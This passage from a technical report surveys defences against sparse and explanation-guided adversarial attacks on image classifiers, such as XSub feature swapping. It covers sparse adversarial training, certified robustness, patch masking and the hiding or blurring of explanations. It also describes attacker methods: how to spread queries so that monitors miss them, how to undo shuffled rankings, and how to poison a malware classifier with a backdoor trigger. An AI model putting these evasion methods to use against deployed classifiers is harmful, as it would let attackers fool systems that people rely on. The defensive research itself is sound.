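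These networks also learned some resistance that works only against the attack used in training. At 20 pixels, sTRADES keeps at least 80% of its labels against that attack but 61.4% against Sparse-RS, which ignores gradients and tries random pixels. Testing only against the training attack can therefore be misleading. Zhong and Liu tested a network trained with an older method, which used a weaker sparse attack called PGD₀. The network kept 61.1% of its labels against PGD₀ but 4.5% against sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which combines their own attack with Sparse-RS.

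The same tests suggest that sparse training may make explanations less useful to an attacker. On most of the CIFAR-10 networks, the attack tended to lower the margin more when it changed the pixels that the gradient ranked highest. On sAT and sTRADES, this relationship was slightly reversed, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.17. If SHAP scores were misleading in the same way, XSub would pick poor pixels to swap, but honest users would also get poor explanations. These correlations come from partly attacked images, so they are only weak evidence about attributions for clean ones.

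The GRS tests on ImageNet included no network trained on sparse attacks. The most robust of the five networks tested was XCiT-S12, a vision transformer trained against small changes across the whole picture. It kept 44.6% of labels when 20 pixels were changed, 26.4% at 50 pixels and 14.5% at 100. A standard ResNet-50, which gets about 76% of clean pictures right, kept 17.2%, 3.3% and 0.9%. Fifty pixels are 0.1% of each picture, so a person could easily miss them.

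### Making the training faster

Sparse adversarial training is slow because each batch needs twenty rounds of attack. On one graphics card, it takes about five and a half hours for a CIFAR-10 network and nearly two weeks for a network on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The ImageNet-100 accuracy is encouraging, though. The network trained with sAT labelled 86.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 61.2% when sAA changed 200 pixels.

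Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried training with a single-round attack. With sAT, robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to zero because the network had learned to resist little besides that attack. In one case it correctly labelled 90.4% of pictures from the one-round attack but only 77.5% of clean ones. They traced the failure to which pixels the attack changed. One round isn't enough to find the most damaging pixels, and adjusting how much each pixel changes doesn't fix that.

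They also found that the training loss jumps abruptly when the network's weights change slightly, which makes learning unstable. Their remedy is to smooth it. They train on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures,

loss = (1 − w) × loss on the clean picture + w × loss on the attacked picture

where w is between 0 and 1. They also use soft labels, so the target might be 90% cat and 10% other classes, based partly on the network's own earlier predictions. Soft labels turned out to matter more than the mixed loss. Adding random noise to the training pictures helped as well.

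The resulting method, Fast-LS-ℓ₀, trains in 50 minutes on CIFAR-10. At 20 pixels it reached 63.0% robust accuracy, slightly above the 61.7% of the original sTRADES, but its clean accuracy was 82.5% instead of 89.8%. That is a poor trade-off for a service that is seldom attacked, and the main attraction is the shorter training time. The 63.0% may also be a few points too high, because Zhong and colleagues measured it with sAA, and the robust accuracy of sTRADES fell from 61.3% under sAA to 58.0% under GRS.

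The failed one-round training suggests that training directly on XSub's swaps may fail too. XSub makes one attempt by a fixed rule, so a network could learn to recognise the swaps that rule produces and still fail when the attacker picks a different donor. Varying the donors, positions and number of pixels during training should help, but there seems to be no published test of this.

### A guarantee from incomplete pictures

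Even GRS can miss a successful change, so robust accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Randomised ablation gives a lower limit. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, make thousands of copies of a picture, keeping a few random pixels in each and blanking out the rest. A network trained on such copies labels each one, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

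Each pixel gets six numbers, the three colour values and 1 minus each of them, so that the network can distinguish a blank pixel from a black one. A black pixel becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and a blank pixel is six zeros.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels. If each copy keeps 75 of them, any given pixel appears in 75/1,024, or 7.3%, of the copies. When an attacker alters one pixel, the other 92.7% of the copies are unchanged and get the same labels. At worst, the correct class loses the votes of all the copies that contain the altered pixel. If it started with more than 57.3% of the votes, it still has more than half and wins.

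For r altered pixels, the share of copies that contain at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(1,024 − r, 75) / C(1,024, 75)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The correct class needs more than 50% plus Δ.

| Altered pixels | Copies with an altered pixel | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | over 57.3% |
| 3 | 20.4% | over 70.4% |
| 5 | 31.7% | over 81.7% |
| 7 | 41.4% | over 91.4% |
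| 9 | 49.7% | over 99.7% |
| 10 | 53.4% | impossible |

If the classifier labels 95% of a picture's copies "cat", that label is therefore guaranteed to withstand any change to seven pixels, but not to eight. The program can't check every possible copy, so it estimates the percentage from 10,000 of them, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

An attribution doesn't help the attacker get around this guarantee. Each copy keeps a random set of pixels, so the most important pixel on the cat's ear appears in 7.3% of the copies, the same share as a pixel in the corner. The certificate already assumes that the classifier's vote changes on every copy containing an altered pixel.

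Levine and Feizi's classifier got 78.25% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures right when it kept 75 pixels, compared with 93.02% for the same type of network without ablation. The median certificate was seven pixels, so at least half of the test pictures had a correct label that no seven-pixel change could alter. On ImageNet, when the classifier kept 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels, the median was 16 pixels and clean accuracy fell from 76.15% to 61%.

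The method can't realistically certify against the 90 pixels that XSub changes on CIFAR-10. For more than half of the copies to contain none of the changed pixels, each copy could keep at most seven pixels. Even with 25 pixels kept, the network labelled only 58% of copies correctly.

The classifier can probably withstand more pixel changes than the certificate guarantees. On handwritten digits, the median certificate was eight pixels, but the attack Levine and Feizi tried needed a median of 31 changes. A swapped pixel also won't change the vote of every copy that contains it, since each copy has 74 other pixels. A test would be needed to show how much this helps against swaps.

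### The largest certificates so far

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the pixels among many small networks, with no pixel shared, so altering one pixel can change only one network's vote. With 115 networks on CIFAR-10, each network receives eight or nine pixels spread evenly over the image.

If 71 networks vote "cat", 30 vote "truck" and 14 vote for other classes, the attacker has to turn 21 cat votes into truck votes to change the label, so the label is safe against any 20-pixel change. A second round of voting between the top two classes improves the guarantee because it also counts the networks that first voted for neither.

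| Method on CIFAR-10 | Median certificate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original ablation, 75 pixels kept | 7 pixels | 78.25% |
| Improved ablation | 10 pixels | 64.7% |
| Divided pixels | 10 pixels | 75.0% |
| Divided pixels, 115 networks | 13 pixels | 62.4% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method has a median certificate of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10, which appears to be the largest published. It is about 740 times faster than improved ablation, which needs up to 100,000 copies of each picture, and its guarantee doesn't depend on random samples. With 180 networks, it certifies 41.6% of pictures against any 24-pixel change. That is a better result than sAT's 34.8% at 20 pixels, because sAT's figure only covers pictures that survived one particular attack. sTRADES still has a higher measured score.

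Whether a certificate is worth having depends on K. Giving up 18 points of clean accuracy makes little sense against a one-pixel swap, which works about 10% of the time. Larger swaps would justify giving up more accuracy, but these certificates only cover changes to far fewer than 90 pixels.

The guarantee also covers training data, but it probably wouldn't hold against XSub's backdoor version, because it counts every pixel position that the attacker alters anywhere in the training set. XSub picks the most important pixel of each picture, so 5,000 altered training pictures would probably involve far more than 13 positions.

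Another approach proves that an ordinary network is robust, without blanking out pixels or dividing them up. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) calculates a rough lower bound on the margin under any permitted change. If the bound is above zero, the label is safe. If not, the program splits the problem into smaller cases, for instance by assuming that a particular pixel is altered, and tries again. An exact solver handles the remaining cases.

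This leaves clean accuracy unchanged, but the number of cases to check grows very quickly with the number of pixels changed. There are 178 million ways to choose three pixels from a CIFAR-10 picture. Deng and colleagues tested three-pixel changes on ten CIFAR-10 pictures with a small network. The network labelled nine correctly, and earlier work had found successful attacks on four of those. The verification program proved that four of the remaining five were safe from three-pixel changes, taking about five minutes for each. It did better on pictures of digits and clothing, where it verified 641 of 740 cases for five-pixel changes.

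### Masking a pasted region twice

Pixel certificates cover more than is needed against a pasted object, because they allow for changed pixels scattered anywhere in the picture. Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41% of CIFAR-10 pictures against a change to any 5-by-5 square, while BagCert, which is designed for patches, certified 60%.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal presented in 2022, works with almost any classifier. The defender chooses a set of masks, so that wherever a patch of a given size might be, at least one mask covers it completely. The program then works in two rounds:

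1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the masked pictures. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If some labels differ from the majority, it takes each of those masked pictures and applies every mask again on top of the first. If a picture keeps its label under every second mask, the program returns that label. If none does, it returns the majority label.

The baseball that made a classifier label a grey whale as a great white shark stays visible under most masks, so the majority label is "shark". The mask that covers the ball gives "grey whale". Adding a second mask then hides only part of an ordinary whale picture, so the label should stay the same and the program returns "grey whale". A wrong minority label can't pass this second round, because one of the second masks will cover the ball and change the label to "grey whale".

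The result is guaranteed if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. The defender can check this for test pictures in advance, without simulating an attack. *CertMask* (2025), a newer masking defence, reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% robust accuracy with a vision transformer when a patch covers 2% of the picture. With a ResNet, robust accuracy fell from 68.5% to 54.3% as mask width grew from 56 to 120 pixels.

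Two per cent of a 224-by-224 picture is a square about 32 pixels wide, which is smaller than many objects an attacker might paste. Feature swapping also exploits a classifier's dependence on particular features, and that dependence can break the condition behind the guarantee. A classifier that depends on a cat's ears may fail when a mask hides them, even if nobody has attacked the picture. Swaps in several distant places are also a problem because no single mask covers them all. But the method should handle a one-pixel swap, or any group of swapped pixels that fits under one mask, as long as the classifier passes the check.

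### Training on spliced pictures

Many developers already train classifiers on pictures that look like region swaps, though they do it to improve ordinary accuracy. CutMix, which Yun and colleagues introduced in 2019, pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. If a block of 90 truck pixels replaces part of a CIFAR-10 cat picture, the label becomes 91% cat and 9% truck.

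This could help or hurt. Training with this target teaches the network that a small block of truck should have only a small effect, which helps if the network would otherwise switch to "truck". But it also teaches the network to raise the probability of "truck" when the block is present, whereas a defender wants it to ignore the block. Nothing in the training teaches the network that an inserted part may be an attack.

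Saliency-guided variants come closer to XSub's method. SaliencyMix pastes in a rectangle from around the most noticeable part of the donor picture, so the rectangle shows a truck's cab more often than a patch of road. However, SaliencyMix still sets the label by area.

SnapMix sets the label by importance, which is riskier. In the invented cat example, the ears supplied 45 of the 81 points, or 56%. If a dog's ears were equally important to "dog" and replaced the cat's, the label would be 44% cat and 56% dog, and training would teach the network to give the answer the attacker wants.

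A defender could instead keep the original label at 100%, which would turn the splicing into adversarial training on swaps. Deciding how much of the picture to replace is difficult. If the donor covers all the features that identify the cat, the network can only get the label right by guessing from the background, and an attacker could exploit that reliance on the background. Small swaps that leave some of the cat's features visible should be safer to train on. Nobody seems to have tested either kind of label against XSub.

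## Would hiding or blurring explanations stop the attack?

Withholding explanations would remove the easiest way to plan a feature swap, but an attacker could still train a substitute classifier and use explanations of that instead. Blurring an explanation can hide which pixel matters most, but an attacker can still see which region matters most, which is all they need to paste in an object. None of the evidence comes from feature swaps. The main defence, XRand, protects malware classifiers, and most of the work on images aims to keep training data or patients' scans private.

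### Two uploads per picture

An XSub attacker needs the pixel rankings for the target picture and for several candidate donors. The attacker also needs each candidate's highest score, to choose a donor by comparing these scores. A service that published ranks without scores would therefore stop the attacker from choosing a donor this way, but not from making the swap.

Suppose an XSub attacker tries ten candidates from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, using 100 explained queries. Each picture attacked then takes one more explained query and one upload of the altered version, so attacking 1,000 pictures takes 2,100 queries in total. Zhong and Liu note that black-box sparse attacks usually need thousands of queries for a single picture. With a limit of 500 uploads a day, such an attack would get through less than one picture a day, but the XSub attacker would finish all 1,000 in five days.

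A monitor that looks for repeated, similar queries would detect little either. The donor candidates are unrelated photographs, and each target appears only twice, as it might if an ordinary user re-saved and re-uploaded a picture. *SoK*, the review of privacy attacks, points out that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. It also notes that one request for an explanation may involve many runs of the model, so counting requests to enforce a limit understates how much each answer reveals.

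The service has already seen every picture it explained, so it could return the same label when a new upload differs from one of them in only a few pixels. That should defeat a one-pixel swap, even from a second account, but it wouldn't help if the attacker got the ranking elsewhere.

### How XRand shuffles the ranking

*XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022), an earlier defence against explanation-guided attacks, shares two authors with XSub. It protects a malware classifier that returns SHAP explanations with its answers and trains partly on programs that users submit. The attacker adds up the SHAP values of many programs to find the features that most strongly suggest "harmless", then submits training programs that contain a trigger made of those features. Malware with the same trigger later passes as harmless.

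XRand uses local differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit what published results reveal about the true data. Changing the true data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε hides more, because this factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

1. The service adds up the SHAP values over its own data and ranks the features.
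2. For each of the top k features, a random draw decides whether it keeps its place or trades places with one of the next τ features. In the experiments τ was 50.
3. When a user submits a program, the service computes its SHAP values and adjusts them as little as possible so that the traded features appear in their new places.

The draw is more likely to pick trades that do little damage to the explanation. A SHAP explanation is a simple linear model of the classifier, and the damage is the increase in that model's error when it predicts the classifier's output on slightly altered programs. The service makes the draws once and reuses them, so an attacker can't average out the randomness by asking repeatedly.

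A top feature keeps its place with probability

e^β / (e^β + τ − 1)

where β depends on ε. If ten features share a total ε of 1 equally, each gets 0.1. The privacy condition then limits e^β to e^0.1 × 49 × q, where q is the probability of drawing the least likely partner. With 50 partners, q is at most 1/50, so e^β is at most 1.083 and the feature keeps its place at most 2.2% of the time. XRand therefore moves nearly every top feature.

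When 1% of the training data was poisoned, XRand cut the attack's success rate on one malware classifier from 77.8% to 10.2%, with ε at 1. On a neural network, the rate fell to 5.3% with ε at 10. Nguyen and colleagues also report that the explanations remained about as faithful as before, which they tested by erasing the top 20% of features and measuring how far the prediction moved. But the top 20% is about 470 of the 2,351 features, and XRand shuffles only the first 60 or so, most of which stay inside the erased group. An analyst who reads only the first ten features in an explanation would lose much more than this test suggests.

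XRand would need redesigning for pictures. It protects one fixed list of features for the whole dataset, which makes sense when each feature always means the same thing, but a cat's ear can be anywhere in a photograph. With k at 10 and τ at 50, XRand would shuffle the scores of about 60 of the 1,024 pixel positions in a CIFAR-10 picture and leave the rest unchanged, so the most important pixel would often still rank first.

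A version that shuffled each picture's own ranking would fit better, but it would need a much wider shuffle against large swaps. An attacker who takes the top 90 pixels gets all of the first 60, whatever their order. Hiding the top 90 means setting k to 90, and XRand requires τ to be at least as large as k, so the shuffle would cover at least 180 pixels, or 18% of the picture. The service would also have to reuse a shuffle for near-identical uploads. Otherwise, the attacker could change one corner pixel at a time, collect many shuffled rankings and average them.

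### What the neighbouring pixels give away

Vu and colleagues object that defences such as XRand ignore the correlations between features in images. Suppose the most important pixel has a score of 9, and the defence trades it with a pixel that scores 1. The published scores around it might then be:

```
6  8  7
7  1  8
5  7  6
```

The eight neighbours average 6.75, so the 1 in the middle looks out of place. An attacker could fill it in with a median filter, the same tool defenders use to remove swapped pixels. Often the attacker wouldn't need to, because replacing one of the pixels that scored 8 would remove much of the same information.

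Pixel-level SHAP maps are less smooth than this invented grid, so the guess would be rougher in practice, and it seems no one has published a test of it. The closest evidence comes from tables of personal data. *SoK* describes experiments in which the developers had removed a person's race or sex from the model's input, but attackers still inferred it from explanations because other features were correlated with it.

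### Coarser and noisier heat maps

Averaging the scores over whole blocks avoids leaving such a hole. In *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, Manna and Sett (2024) did this with explanations of chest X-rays to hide the contribution of any 16 pixels on a heat map with values from 0 to 255. With ε at 4, adding noise to each pixel separately would require noise with an average size of 255 × 16 / 4 = 1,020, which would make the map unreadable. Averaging over blocks of 14 by 14 pixels first reduces the required noise by a factor of 196, to about 5.

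In a 224-by-224 picture, the attacker would then see 256 block scores instead of 50,176 pixel scores. An attacker who wanted to swap one pixel would have to guess among the 196 pixels in the best block, but one who wanted to paste in an object would lose very little, since the map still shows where to put it. The method doesn't suit CIFAR-10 pictures, because one block covers nearly half their width.

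The blurred maps differed a lot from the originals, with an average structural similarity between 0.43 and 0.56 (1 means identical), depending on the explanation method and the diagnosis. The physicians whom Manna and Sett consulted still found them useful when ε was 4 or more, and preferred integrated gradients and a gradient-based form of SHAP. Grad-CAM was ruled out because its map has only 7 by 7 or 8 by 8 cells, too few to stay readable once noise is added. The physicians' opinions don't show whether the maps led to better diagnoses.

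Newer work reports smaller losses, but it defends against a different attack. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop attackers from using an explanation to work out whether a picture was in the training data. It tested 15 explanation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs, and reduced the leak by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness below 3.3%. For some methods, it caps extreme scores, sets weak ones to zero and adds noise. Zeroing the weak scores still leaves the strong ones visible, and those are the ones a feature-swapping attack needs. Capping could help by making several top pixels tie, so that noise decides their order, but the attacker would still know which pixels were in the tied group. For SHAP, which XSub uses, DeepLeak only searches for better settings.

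The 3.3% is also limited evidence of how useful the explanations are to users. Ben Hmida and colleagues measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the picture changes slightly, but an explanation can be stable and still point to the wrong pixels. *TIER* (2026) protects training data by changing how the network learns, and is also designed to keep the attribution maps close to the originals. Keeping them close helps users, but it preserves the information that a feature swap relies on.

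*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that adding fresh noise to every explanation would give a user who asks twice about the same picture two different explanations, which undermines trust in both. Fixed noise avoids this and also stops the attacker from averaging the noise out.

### Explaining a substitute instead

The main objection to all these measures is that the attacker may not need the service's explanations. Someone who wants to fool a classifier of cats and trucks can train another classifier on public pictures, use it to rank the pixels, and send the service only the image with the features already swapped.

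Withholding explanations makes it harder to copy the service's own classifier. According to *SoK*, a copy of a handwritten-digit classifier needed 10 gradient explanations to reach 95% accuracy, or 1,000 queries that returned only labels. On CIFAR-10, a copying method that starts without images needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81% accuracy with gradient explanations and 20 million without them. Slightly altering the explanations helped far less, lowering the accuracy of copies by at most 0.65 percentage points in one experiment.

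Explanations from an independently trained substitute only roughly match those from the real classifier. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps from networks trained on people's judgements of image authenticity. Maps from different architectures agreed only moderately, much less than maps from the same architecture, and the agreement varied widely between pictures. Explanations transfer better between related designs. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), a program trained to explain one vision transformer lost little accuracy when used to explain another.

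Sparse attacks show a similar pattern. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, built attacks on a ResNet-50 and tested them on ten other ImageNet networks. The attacks changed about 10% of the pixels, by at most 10/255 per value.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Five other convolutional networks | Five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
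| Sparse-PGD | 99.95% | 20.27% | 6.93% |
| TSAA | 75.41% | 25.23% | 7.48% |
| EGS-TSSA | 76.81% | 29.24% | 8.87% |
| GPG with density control | 83.12% | 42.09% | 13.45% |

The last three attacks train a network to generate the changes. EGS-TSSA extends TSAA by limiting the changes to regions that the ResNet-50 relies on, so it is the closest of the four to an explanation-guided attack. That guidance came with a gain of only four points on convolutional networks and about one on transformers. These figures are averages, and results for individual models varied widely. The attack in the last row fooled a wider version of ResNet-50 74% of the time but Inception-v3 only 14%, so a service has some reason to keep its architecture secret.

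Modas and colleagues likewise found that changes from their sparse attack fooled other networks only to some extent, and more often when the changes were made using a larger network and tried on a smaller one. Patches may carry over to other networks even less well. The patches in *Sparse-RS* (2020), designed to force a chosen label on any picture, worked on new pictures but not on another architecture.

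None of these attacks used donor features, so they could make feature swapping look easier or harder to stop than it is. Optimised pixels exploit the quirks of one network, and a single donor pixel chosen from a substitute's ranking might do the same. But any network that has learned to recognise dogs should classify a dog's face as a dog, and an attacker can see that the face matters without software. Hiding explanations should therefore help more against scattered pixels than against pasted regions.

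Vu and colleagues didn't test randomly chosen pixels, so it is also possible that hiding the ranking would achieve almost nothing when alpha is 100.

An attacker without explanations can also use a trial-and-error sparse attack, but this requires many nearly identical uploads, which query monitoring can detect. Monitoring is therefore more useful when the service also withholds explanations.

### Delaying explanations or limiting who sees them

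Delaying explanations would usually hurt honest users more than attackers. An attacker can prepare the donors weeks ahead and wait another day for a stored picture's ranking, but a doctor may need the explanation before deciding on treatment. A delay makes more sense for live video, where the scene has changed by the time the explanation arrives.

Manna and Sett propose limiting access instead. Their system sends the label and the blurred explanation to a physician through an encrypted channel, and the patient sees them only after the physician approves. An outsider who could upload pictures would get no ranking back. But the attacker needs only one explanation of the target picture, which a patient might share or a thief might copy from storage. *SoK* therefore recommends treating stored explanations as sensitive records, with limits on who can open them and how long the service keeps them.

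Withholding explanations altogether would prevent those leaks, but a physician could no longer check whether the classifier relied on the lung or on a label at the edge of the scan. For large images, a service could show block-level maps to everyone and give pixel scores only to vetted auditors. This would keep much of what the physicians found useful. Outsiders would not get the exact ranking that XSub uses, but they could still see where to paste an object.
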